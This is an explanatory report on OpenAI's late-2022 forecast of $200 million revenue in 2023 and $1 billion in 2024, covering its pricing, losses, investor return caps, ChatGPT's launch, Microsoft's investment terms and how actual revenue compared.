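# OpenAI's 2022 forecast of $1 billion in revenue by 2024

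## OpenAI's business at the end of 2022

In late 2022, OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, told investors to expect $200 million in revenue in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. Reuters first reported the forecast on 15 December, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, in *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022).

In 2022, OpenAI forecast its revenue, before costs, for whole years. Much of the later reporting on the company instead uses annualised revenue, which Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati define in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* as the past month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In late 2023, OpenAI was taking in about $133 million a month, or $1.6 billion annualised, according to Bend Bulletin's *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace* (2024). Its revenue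 for 2023 as a whole was lower because it had earned much less in the earlier months.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other technology figures founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), technology that can handle the wide range of tasks a human can. The computing this required cost more than donors were giving, so in 2019 the laboratory set up a for-profit arm to raise capital. When it announced the change, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it could build the most value by concentrating on new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to produce a return only after creating safe AGI. It released its first commercial products in 2020.

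### Products and prices

Until 2023, OpenAI earned most of its money from software developers (SiliconANGLE, 2024), who paid to use its models in their own software through an interface called an API. By November 2022, the API offered GPT-3, which writes and edits text; Codex, which writes code; Embeddings, which turns text into numbers so programs can search and compare it; and DALL-E, which generates images.

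OpenAI charged for text by the token, a fragment of a word. A thousand tokens come to about 750 words. GPT-3 came in four sizes, from Ada, the smallest and cheapest, to Davinci. On 1 September 2022, OpenAI cut the price of all four. *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (Angela, 2022), a staff post on the company's developer forum, attributed the cut to models that had become cheaper to run. The last column of the table shows the cost of 20,000 words at the new prices.

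| Model | Per 1,000 tokens, before | Per 1,000 tokens, from September 2022 | 20,000 words, from September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | $0.06 | $0.02 | about 53 cents |
| Curie | $0.006 | $0.002 | about 5 cents |
| Babbage | $0.0012 | $0.0005 | about 1.3 cents |
| Ada | $0.0008 | $0.0004 | about 1.1 cents |

Dastin and colleagues gave the price of 20,000 words as a penny or a little more. That is right for the two weakest models but about fifty times too low for the strongest, Davinci. Even at Davinci's price, OpenAI would have had to process 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly a trillion words, to earn $28 million from that model alone, and 50 trillion tokens to earn $1 billion.

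Some of OpenAI's customers were bringing in more revenue than OpenAI itself. Jasper, a start-up that used OpenAI's models to draft advertisements, emails and blog posts for marketers, expected about $80 million in revenue in 2022, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. That was nearly three times OpenAI's total revenue for the year.

OpenAI charged the public and developers different prices for DALL-E 2, the 2022 version of its image generator. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), the public paid $15 for 115 credits, each good for about four images, so an image cost a little over three cents. Developers got access on 3 November and paid between 1.6 and 2 cents an image depending on its size, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI Launches API For Text-to-Image Generator DALL-E*. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported that more than 3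 million people were using DALL-E and making over 4 million images a day. Much of this use probably earned OpenAI nothing, because every user received 15 free credits a month after their first month, enough for about 60 images. Across 3 million users, that allowance comes to about 6 million free images a day, more than they were making.

Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, sold the same models through Azure, its cloud computing service. The text prices in Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Legacy Pricing* match OpenAI's exactly, so customers chose between the two sellers for reasons other than price. The used-car dealer CarMax bought through Microsoft and used the models to write thousands of summaries of customer reviews. The arrangement meant that OpenAI did not need a large sales force of its own. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn (2023) for the Fortune article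 *The inside story of ChatGPT* that hiring thousands of salespeople might have changed what the company was, and that Microsoft already had them.

### Revenue, spending and the loss

The available figures for OpenAI's 2022 revenue agree closely. SiliconANGLE and Bend Bulletin, relaying reporting by the technology news site The Information, give $28 million. Kahn saw company documents that projected just under $30 million. Since that was a projection, $28 million is probably more accurate.

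The same documents put the year's bill for computing and data at $416.45 million. The staff of around 300 would cost another $89.31 million, and other operating expenses would add $38.75 million. Computing and data took more than three quarters of the budget, or about $15 for every dollar that customers paid.

Kahn also reported a projected "net loss" of $544.5 million, excluding employee stock options. That figure matches the sum of the three cost items, $544.51 million, without subtracting revenue. On these figures, the operating loss (operating costs minus revenue, before interest and other financial items) would be about $515 million. Perhaps OpenAI had about $30 million in other costs, which would make the reported loss correct, but the simpler explanation is that the article mislabeled total spending as a net loss.

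Three people with knowledge of OpenAI's finances told Erin Woo and Amir Efrati of The Information that the company's losses roughly doubled in 2022, to around $540 million, as it trained its models and hired key employees from Google. This supports the higher number, but it may not be independent confirmation, because the three may have read the same documents. A range of $515 million to $545 million covers both readings, and on either one OpenAI spent eighteen or nineteen times what it earned.

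### The $100 million target

OpenAI had meant to earn much more. The goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, according to notes written at the time by Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's applied AI and partnerships work before becoming chief technology officer that year. The notes were reported by GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents from Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman, its chief executive, of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Murati also gave sworn testimony in the case. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said OpenAI needed to reach the $100 million goal to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI enlarged its sales and marketing team and built up its business with large companies.

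The pressure caused resentment among the executives. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from 30 September 2022 in which Murati listed complaints about Altman's management. One was that doing what users wanted was not in the company's DNA. She also recorded Altman's position that it did not matter how they reached the $100 million.

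OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was about $28 million, or 28% of its $100 million target. Around the time it was missing this target, it told investors to expect $200 million in 2023.

It is harder to tell how firm Microsoft's condition was, because Murati was recording Altman's account of what two Microsoft executives had said, and Altman had an obvious reason to make the number sound urgent to staff. Musk's lawyers also chose which documents to file. The evidence that the target existed is stronger, because Murati wrote it down months before anyone knew how the year would end. Microsoft invested in January 2023 despite the missed target, but by then it also had ChatGPT to consider.

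### Limits on investors' returns

OpenAI's unusual capped-profit structure, adopted in 2019, limited each investor's return to a fixed multiple of the sum invested, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. For the first round of backers, including Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the multiple was 100, so an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board also controlled the company, and investors signed documents accepting that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost their whole investment.

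The most often quoted cap, 100 times the amount invested, did not apply to every investor. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds and would negotiate the cap with each investor. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post on an internet forum. Microsoft was not in the first round, and OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap when Kahn (2019) asked about it for *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*.

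People disagreed from the start about whether the caps limited anything. OpenAI argued that AGI would be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity through the nonprofit. In a July 2019 email, which GeekWire found among the court filings, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and called it neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Hood expected Microsoft's real gain to come from selling cloud computing. A limit of 100 times the investment was a remote concern for a company with $28 million in revenue. A single-digit limit is more likely to reduce an investor's return, since successful start-ups sometimes return ten times what a late investor paid. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind the structure.

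Outsiders could also buy in through secondary sales, in which staff or early investors sell shares they already hold. These sales set a price for the company but bring it no new money. In 2021 the investment firms Tiger Global, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz bought shares in a tender offer, an organised secondary sale, that valued OpenAI at about $14 billion. By December 2022 a more recent secondary sale had valued the company at $20 billion, according to one of Reuters' sources. That was about 700 times its revenue for the year.

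### The launch of ChatGPT

ChatGPT began as a way to improve OpenAI's existing models. GPT-3 was powerful but hard to steer. Early in 2022, a team decided that conversation would be a good setting for training a model by trial and error, since people's replies would show where it had gone wrong. As OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post, human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to train it to give the answers people preferred. ChatGPT was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year.

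OpenAI nearly did not release ChatGPT. Brockman told Kahn that test users had not taken to it because they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then turned to specialist chatbots for particular professions, but ran into trouble there too, partly because it lacked suitable data. It decided to release the general version to the public almost as a last resort. Brockman admitted he had doubted that it would work.

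OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", saying it wanted to collect feedback. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two members of the nonprofit's board, testified in the Musk case that they found out from screenshots on social media. Kahn raised the possibility that the release might be connected to the fundraising then under way, but OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence. The response seems to have surprised the company. More than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days, and Altman later said he would have expected about a tenth of the attention.

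Alan Cowen, a former Google researcher who runs the start-up Hume AI, told Dastin and colleagues that OpenAI had probably never intended to make a business of ChatGPT. He thought it served as a demonstration and a free source of human feedback, and that the company had started thinking about charging only because usage grew so fast. Altman called the operating costs "eye-watering" and put them at "single-digit cents" of computing per interaction. At one to nine cents each, a million people using ChatGPT once a day would cost OpenAI $300,000 to $2.7 million a month. Its revenue from all customers averaged about $2.3 million a month in 2022.

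## What OpenAI told investors

Three sources familiar with OpenAI's recent pitch to investors told Dastin and colleagues at Reuters that the company expected $200 million in revenue in 2023 and $1 billion "by 2024". An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on the company's finances or strategy. The story included no explanation of how OpenAI arrived at either figure.

Better evidence came in January 2023, when Fortune obtained documents from the fundraising. On 10 January, Mathews and Kahn (2023) wrote in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* that the magazine had independently verified the $1 billion figure. Two weeks later, Kahn reported that the documents forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024. The documents contained no projection of how OpenAI's costs might grow and no date for reaching a profit. OpenAI and Microsoft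 declined to comment.

Reuters' sources may have read the same documents that Fortune later saw, so the two accounts may not be independent. Together they establish what OpenAI told investors, but not whether the company had good grounds for its forecast.

The two outlets also worded the second figure differently. Reuters' "by 2024" could mean that OpenAI would reach a pace of $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month, before 2024 began. Kahn's wording makes the figure a total for calendar year 2024, which fits better with OpenAI's forecast of $200 million for 2023. If monthly revenue had grown by the same percentage each month from its 2022 average of $2.3 million to $83 million in December 2023, OpenAI would have taken in about $314 million in 2023, well above that forecast.

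### The growth it implied

OpenAI forecast that its revenue, $28 million in 2022, would grow roughly sevenfold in 2023 and fivefold in 2024, or about 36-fold over the two years.

The size of the first of those steps depends on which 2022 revenue figure an investor had. Sources told Mathews and Kahn that revenue that year was about $35 million, which would make the growth in 2023 a little under sixfold. An analysis of the documents by Fortune (2023), published on 11 January, suggests a similar figure. OpenAI expected costs of around $544.5 million and a loss of more than $508 million for 2022, which leaves about $36 million in revenue. The analysis also confirms that the $544.5 million Kahn later called a net loss was total spending. If the lower revenue figure of $28 million is right, OpenAI was starting from less revenue than some investors believed.

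The 2023 figure was harder to reach than the 2024 one. To take in $200 million in 2023, starting from $2.3 million a month, OpenAI would have had to increase its monthly revenue by about 28% every month, reaching around $46 million in December. Growth of about 9% a month from there would have brought in $1 billion in 2024.

OpenAI missed its internal target of $100 million for 2022, which was a reason for caution. It is unclear whether the investors who heard the pitch knew this, because the target became widely known only through the Musk lawsuit.

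### What the price assumed

Investors often price a business that has no profits by its revenue multiple, which is its valuation divided by its yearly revenue. According to Mathews and Kahn, citing The Information, the buyers in the 2022 secondary sale that valued OpenAI at $20 billion were Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global, Andreessen Horowitz and Bedrock Capital. Three of those firms are also reported to have bought in the 2021 tender offer, at a valuation of about $14 billion, so either they bought twice or one of the accounts is wrong about which sale they bought in.

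In early January 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was discussing a new tender offer at a higher valuation of about $29 billion, according to Sriram at Reuters. Under the proposal, the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Founders Fund would buy at least $300 million of shares from employees and other holders. The news site Semafor reported the same valuation for Microsoft's proposed investment, according to Dawn's *Microsoft in talks to invest $10bn in ChatGPT owner* (2023). Mathews and Kahn treated the two as separate transactions and verified the $29 billion valuation for the tender offer.

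| Revenue | Multiple at $20 billion | Multiple at $29 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: $28 million | about 700 | about 1,000 |
| 2023 forecast: $200 million | 100 | 145 |
| 2024 forecast: $1 billion | 20 | 29 |

The valuation rose by 45% between the two sales, but the revenue forecast Fortune found in January was the same one Reuters had reported in December. Buyers at the $29 billion valuation were therefore paying more for each dollar of forecast revenue, presumably because ChatGPT's popularity had made them more confident in the forecast or in what would follow it.

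In August 2024, investors were discussing a $100 billion valuation for OpenAI, whose revenue was reportedly just over $3 billion. Fortune (2024) put the valuation at more than 30 times revenue. A buyer at the $29 billion valuation in January 2023 was paying almost the same multiple, but on revenue that OpenAI did not expect to earn until 2024.

Even a buyer who believed the forecast needed OpenAI to keep growing long after 2024. To triple an investment made at a $29 billion valuation, the buyer would need the company to be worth at least $87 billion. If investors then valued it at ten times its revenue, OpenAI would need $8.7 billion in annual revenue, nearly nine times its 2024 forecast, and more if it issued new shares in the meantime. The buyer also had to assume that revenue would eventually exceed costs, and the documents contained no guidance on costs beyond 2022.

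*How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) explained that, unlike ordinary shares, these carried a capped claim on future profits, and that the venture firms that bought them through tender offers received no board seats and no control over the company. Fortune's analysis of the documents put the most that venture buyers could receive at $150 billion. If OpenAI had kept all $1 billion of its forecast 2024 revenue as profit and paid that amount to those buyers every year, it would have needed 150 years to reach the limit. The forecast could serve as evidence that customers would pay for the technology, but large returns depended on OpenAI becoming a much bigger business.

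### Investors who declined and investors who bought

Some large venture capital firms turned OpenAI down during 2022. People who knew about the fundraising and had not invested told Dastin and colleagues that these firms doubted OpenAI could justify a higher valuation or compete with rivals such as Google. The reporters described the limit on returns as another unusual restriction for venture capital, but did not say the firms had objected to it.

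The multiples make the objection to the price easy to understand. Liz Hoffman and Reed Albergotti of Semafor made a similar point, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Semafor* (2023), that $29 billion was a big valuation for a company that "hasn’t yet figured out its business model". OpenAI had paying customers, but it had not shown that it could charge them more than it cost to serve them.

Google was a concern because it had built a comparable chatbot, LaMDA. It was holding LaMDA back because mistakes might harm users and its own reputation. This gave OpenAI an opening, but by January Google was reportedly planning to show a search engine with chatbot features within the year. Among smaller rivals, Cohere had raised $125 million in 2022, Stability AI $101 million and Adept $65 million. Another concern was whether any company could keep a lead. Marc Warner, who runs the London AI company Faculty,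 told Kahn that general-purpose algorithms had historically been too hard to defend for one company to capture all the returns. He gave the example of image recognition, which began at large technology companies and then spread everywhere. If language models did the same, OpenAI might reach $1 billion in revenue and still have to cut its prices to keep its customers.

Other investors still wanted to buy. According to Kahn's sources, they sought far more shares than were for sale in the January tender offer, at a time when many start-ups were struggling to raise money and investors were asking highly valued companies to show a profit. David Beisel of NextView Ventures, which was not taking part, told Fortune that OpenAI offered venture firms an early way into "the next potential platform shift", a change in the basic technology on which other companies build their products. On that view, an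 investor could accept that OpenAI was expensive relative to its 2024 revenue and still want a stake, because the gains from such a shift might come many years later. Fortune also noted that buyers might not have to wait for profits, since an active market in OpenAI's shares could let them sell to someone else.

The oversubscription is weaker evidence for the $29 billion valuation than it may appear. The planned $300 million sale covered only about 1% of the company at that price, so a few enthusiastic firms could set the valuation while sceptics stayed away. Taylor (2023) reports in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* that the sale went through in April 2023 at a slightly lower valuation of around $27 billion.

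### Did the forecast include ChatGPT?

None of these accounts gives a date for the forecast, so OpenAI could have drawn it up before or after it released ChatGPT on 30 November. The fundraising began before the release. Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion as early as April 2022, according to testimony in the Musk trial that GeekWire reported, and court filings show the two companies negotiating from that summer. OpenAI told Kahn it was a coincidence that ChatGPT launched during a fundraising. The early start of the talks supports this to the extent that OpenAI did not need ChatGPT to open them, but it could still have hurried the launch to help close them.

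The documents are harder to date. Semafor reported on 9 January that prospective investors had received them "in recent weeks" and that OpenAI had aimed to complete the deal by the end of 2022. That suggests OpenAI sent them in late November or December, shortly before or after ChatGPT's launch. Kahn described the company as expecting rapid growth, with ChatGPT as a "siren song to lure customers", so by January, at least, the chatbot was part of the case for the forecast.

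OpenAI more likely worked out the revenue figures during the months of negotiation, then cited ChatGPT as a reason to believe them. Reuters had the numbers only 15 days after ChatGPT launched as a research preview, when OpenAI was still working out how to charge for it. OpenAI could have revised its forecast in that time, but it would have had very little to base the revision on. An earlier copy of the pitch would settle the question, but none of the reporting describes one.

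It is also unknown how the revenue would divide among the API, DALL-E, a paid version of ChatGPT and a share of what Microsoft earned by selling OpenAI's models. Mathews and Kahn could not establish how much of Microsoft's revenue from those models went back to OpenAI. The $1 billion is labelled "ChatGPT’s expected revenue in 2024" in a highlighted figure in Kahn's article, but this must be a mistake, because the figure compares it with $30 million in 2022, when ChatGPT was free, and the article's main text gives both as revenue for the whole company.

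The mix mattered because each product would have had to succeed in a different way. OpenAI would have had to process 10 trillion tokens to earn $200 million from developers at the September 2022 price of its strongest text model. Earning the same amount from ChatGPT subscriptions, which OpenAI introduced in February 2023 at $20 a month, would have required about 830,000 people paying for a full year, and earning $1 billion would have required about 4.2 million. Investors in December 2022 had some evidence that businesses would pay for AI writing tools. Gil Elbaz, co-founder of the venture firm TenOneTen, told Reuters that marketing was one of the clearest uses for chatbots. Investors had almost no evidence about how many consumers would pay for a chatbot.

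Later figures don't settle whether the forecast counted on ChatGPT subscriptions. By September 2024, OpenAI expected $2.7 billion from ChatGPT that year and $1 billion from other businesses using its technology, according to a New York Times report that Willison (2024) quotes. The revenue from those businesses alone would have matched the 2022 forecast, so OpenAI could have forecast $1 billion without counting on subscriptions. But ChatGPT's fame also brought in business customers, so the match doesn't prove that the forecast left subscriptions out.

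### The missing costs

Without a cost projection, the revenue forecast is consistent with either a profit or a very large loss. If OpenAI had met the forecast and held its spending at the 2022 level of about $545 million, it would have lost around $345 million in 2023 and made a profit of about $455 million in 2024. If costs had grown in line with revenue, it would have spent more than $19 billion in 2024 to bring in $1 billion in revenue.

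Both cases are unrealistic. OpenAI spent much of its budget on training models and paying researchers, and those costs don't necessarily rise with each new customer. But running the models costs more as usage grows, and the free version of ChatGPT added to that expense without bringing in revenue. Fortune suggested that Microsoft's data centres and sales staff might help OpenAI keep its spending stable. But sources told Mathews and Kahn that OpenAI meant to spend the new money on computing, research and staff, so investors had good reason to expect its costs to rise.

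## The forecast and Microsoft's 2023 investment

Microsoft had been OpenAI's main backer for more than three years when Reuters reported the forecast. It invested $1 billion in July 2019, with an option to add another $1 billion, and received a licence to sell OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to supply its cloud computing. In February 2021, Altman emailed Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", according to GeekWire. The next month, the two companies agreed that Microsoft would invest up to $2 billion more. The public did not learn of this second investment until January 2023.

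In April 2022, Nadella was already uneasy about Microsoft's next investment in OpenAI. He wrote in an internal email, which Musk's lawyer Steven Molo presented at the trial, that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had built its first personal computers around Microsoft's operating system in the early 1980s, and Microsoft later outgrew IBM.

The talks with OpenAI began only that summer, so Microsoft's executives had presumably discussed the investment among themselves for some months first. GeekWire's figure of $10 billion may be the deal's eventual size, so the executives had not necessarily settled on that amount by April. Either way, Microsoft was considering a further investment about eight months before Reuters reported the forecast.

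Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal on 23 January 2023, but neither announcement gave the amount or mentioned revenue. Microsoft (2023) called it a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" and said it would build more supercomputers for OpenAI, use OpenAI's models across its own products and remain OpenAI's only cloud provider. OpenAI (2023) stressed that it was still a capped-profit company controlled by its nonprofit.

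The figure of up to $10 billion came from press reports. Nadella confirmed it under oath in May 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026). The investment brought Microsoft's total commitment to $13 billion. Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of that by 31 December 2025, according to Game Industry Library's summary of a company filing, *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026 January 2026* (2026).

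### How the companies would divide the profits

Kahn found the terms in the fundraising documents that contained the forecast. OpenAI's first investors would recover their original capital before Microsoft received anything. Microsoft would then take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. After that, it would take 49% until it had earned a profit of $92 billion. The venture investors and OpenAI's employees would take another 49% until they had earned about $150 billion. Once both groups reached their limits, their shares would pass to the nonprofit. Kahn compared the arrangement to lending the company to Microsoft for a period that depended on how quickly OpenAI made money.

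The table uses the forecast to estimate how long that period might have been. It assumes that OpenAI reached $1 billion in revenue in 2024, stayed at that level and, unrealistically, had no costs, so all its revenue was profit. It shows how long each stage would last once the first investors had their capital back.

| Stage | Microsoft's share of profit | Total profit OpenAI would need | Time at $1 billion a year |
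|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft recovers $13 billion | 75% | $17.3 billion | over 17 years |
| Microsoft earns a further $92 billion | 49% | $188 billion | about 188 years |

Microsoft would have waited until 2041 to get its money back, without interest. The accounts are unclear on whether the $92 billion included the original $13 billion. If it did, the second stage would shorten to about 161 years. To recover its investment in five years instead of 17, Microsoft would have needed OpenAI to make a profit of about $3.5 billion a year. At a 20% profit margin, that would have required $17 billion in annual revenue.

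Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that, according to trial testimony, the $92 billion limit was also due to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. The first 20% increase alone would come to $18.4 billion, more than 18 times the revenue OpenAI expected in 2024. If OpenAI's revenue had only met the forecast and stayed there, the limit would have risen much faster than Microsoft's earnings from OpenAI, and the nonprofit would never have received Microsoft's share.

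David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, objected to how the terms treated the nonprofit. He said OpenAI would have needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors in full, and the nonprofit would get $6.08 billion of that, about 2%. Anything beyond the $275 billion would go to the nonprofit, but the annual increases for investors would reduce that amount. Defenders of the deal could answer that there might have been little to divide without Microsoft's money. Nadella made a similar argument when he testified that Microsoft had taken risks no one else would.

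The forecast alone could not justify a $13 billion commitment. Microsoft must have expected OpenAI's revenue to grow far beyond $1 billion, or expected to gain in ways that did not depend on OpenAI's profits. Good evidence supports the second explanation.

### What else Microsoft expected

OpenAI had to pay Microsoft for computing whether or not it made a profit. Nadella testified that Microsoft earned money from the partnership through payments for Azure, a share of profits and a return on its equity. Hood, the chief financial officer, had predicted in 2019 that Azure would bring in the most. OpenAI's costs for 2022 included about $416 million for computing and data, and much of that probably went to Microsoft because Azure was OpenAI's only cloud provider. Some of the new investment would also return to Microsoft as payments for Azure. OpenAI's heavy spending therefore made profits less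 likely but increased Azure's revenue, although Microsoft still had to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity.

OpenAI could also help Microsoft sell cloud computing to other customers. When Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the first investment in June 2019, they argued in part that Azure needed a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what to build, according to GeekWire. Eric Boyd, who ran Microsoft's AI platform, told Kahn in 2023 that training and running OpenAI's models had led to improvements for all Azure customers. Dan Romanoff, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, thought the partnership was good marketing even if it did not noticeably raise Azure's revenue at first.

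Nadella said that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. Across the three deals, Microsoft got a licence to build products on OpenAI's models. The parties called the licence exclusive, although OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology. Microsoft could also place 20 employees inside OpenAI and take part in major decisions that affected its use of the technology. Luciano-Adams reports that the 2023 agreement already gave Microsoft rights to AGI, but Piedmont Exedra dates those rights to a restructuring in 2025. The later date is more likely, because GeekWire also found that, until then, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

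These rights mattered more because Microsoft was giving up some of its own research. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". He testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams and took on "a massive dependency" on a company it did not control. He expressed the same worry in his IBM email. The licence gave Microsoft some protection by letting it keep using what OpenAI had developed and learn from it.

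Microsoft also wanted to catch up with Google. Scott had warned the board in 2019 that Google was ahead in training AI models and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. By January 2023, Microsoft had a more commercial reason to invest. The Information had reported that it planned to add ChatGPT to its search engine, Bing. Bing had about 3% of the world search market, while Google had more than 90%. Google earned $120 billion from search in the first nine months of 2022, a rate of about $160 billion a year, or roughly $1.8 billion for each percentage point of the market. A one-point gain for Bing could have brought Microsoft more revenue in a year than the $1 billion OpenAI forecast for 2024.

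That sum assumes advertisers would have followed users to Bing. In January 2023, nobody knew whether people would want a chatbot in a search engine, especially one that sometimes produced made-up answers. But Microsoft could afford the investment. Kahn calculated that its $13 billion commitment equalled about 15% of its pretax profit for the previous 12 months.

### The $92 billion in the board memo

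In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo on the investment. Molo questioned Nadella about the memo at the trial, and the press described its $92 billion figure in different ways. GeekWire wrote that Smith was projecting a return of that size on the $13 billion investment, while Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called the figure a goal. Luciano-Adams called it a "target redemption amount", which appears to be the contract's own term.

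The figure Smith gave the board was almost certainly the contractual limit on Microsoft's return before the annual increases began. It matches the cap that Kahn had found in OpenAI's fundraising documents three years earlier, and a forecast by Microsoft's own staff would be unlikely to produce exactly the same number. A footnote to the memo set out the 20% annual increase, which makes much more sense as a contract term than as a prediction. Schizer's testimony that every investor had such a target also supports this reading.

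The limit was about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's 2021 remark that the cap had fallen to single digits. Molo pointed out that the 20% increases would roughly double the limit within four years, and he called the terms "not bad." Nadella replied that Molo should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'"

Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping to turn a charity into a source of private profit, so his lawyer wanted it to look as if Microsoft had expected a large return. Nadella was defending Microsoft and wanted the risk to look large. The court ruled against Musk, according to a reading list that includes KQED's *Musk v. Altman was peak Silicon Valley theatrics*. Nadella's answer fairly describes a capped investment in a company that was losing more than $500 million a year. If the only possible results had been $92 billion or nothing, Microsoft would have needed about a one-in-seven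 chance of success to break even on average, ignoring the long wait and its other spending on OpenAI.

### How much the forecast counted

No document made public shows how much weight Microsoft gave the 2022 forecast. The $100 million target for 2022 suggests that Microsoft cared about OpenAI's revenue, and Nadella pressed Altman to start charging for ChatGPT. In mid-January 2023, Altman asked by text message when Microsoft would like the paid version to begin, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best". About two weeks later, Nadella asked how many subscribers had signed up. Altman replied that legal issues had delayed the launch, and that ChatGPT was full at 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

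Those messages suggest that Nadella was watching early sales closely, but he could have done so without trusting the 2024 forecast much. Microsoft also had better information than the venture investors. It supplied OpenAI's computing and sold the same models to its own customers, so it could judge demand from its own records. The forecast may have reassured Microsoft's board that OpenAI was becoming a business, but it was probably a minor reason to invest compared with the technology, the cloud contract and the rivalry with Google.

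### What Microsoft received

Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the partnership had produced about $9.5 billion in direct revenue through March 2025. That was less than Microsoft had committed, and Microsoft still had to cover the costs of serving OpenAI out of it. The Information put the total at more than $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, but its figure covers nine more months and includes sales of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as well as server rentals and revenue-sharing payments.

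The pace then increased sharply. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Foreign Policy Journal*). In the next three months it took in $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Hood's expectation that the cloud business would matter most looks sound so far, at least for revenue. It is harder to say whether the investment has paid off. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI at more than $100 billion by June 2026, including the investment itself, data centres and hosting.

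Microsoft's largest gain on paper is its shareholding. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the profit-sharing terms with ordinary equity and removed the caps. Microsoft then held roughly 27% of the company, which OpenAI valued at about $135 billion. That is more than ten times what Microsoft had committed and nearly 50% more than the original $92 billion cap, although Microsoft would have to find buyers to turn the stake into cash.

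In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, though OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 the companies also made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud provider. They limited OpenAI's total revenue-sharing payments to $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. That limit does not apply to the value of Microsoft's shares.

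## How actual revenue compared

OpenAI's revenue was about five times the forecast it had given investors for 2023 and 3.7 times its forecast for 2024.

| Year | 2022 forecast | Actual revenue | Actual revenue divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $200 million | about $1 billion | about 5 |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $3.7 billion | 3.7 |

The 2024 result is the more reliable of the two. In June 2026 the blogger Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times independently verified the documents. In *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) was inclined to reserve judgment on leaked numbers. The leaked revenue figure, at least, matches the $3.7 billion that OpenAI told prospective investors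 in September 2024 it expected for the year, according to *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024).

The leaked accounts do not give revenue for 2023. The best available total, $1 billion, comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI companies. Epoch AI took it from media reports, which typically rely on investor materials or statements by company leaders. As a rough check, drawing straight lines between the monthly figures that reporters obtained during 2023 gives a total of $860 million to $910 million. Revenue probably rose faster than that in the spring, after OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT, so $1 billion is plausible, though perhaps a little high. Even $860 million would be more than four times the forecast for 2023.

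OpenAI's revenue grew about 36-fold in 2023, as much as the company had forecast for 2023 and 2024 combined. In 2024 it grew about 3.7-fold, less than the fivefold growth OpenAI had forecast for that year, but from a much higher base.

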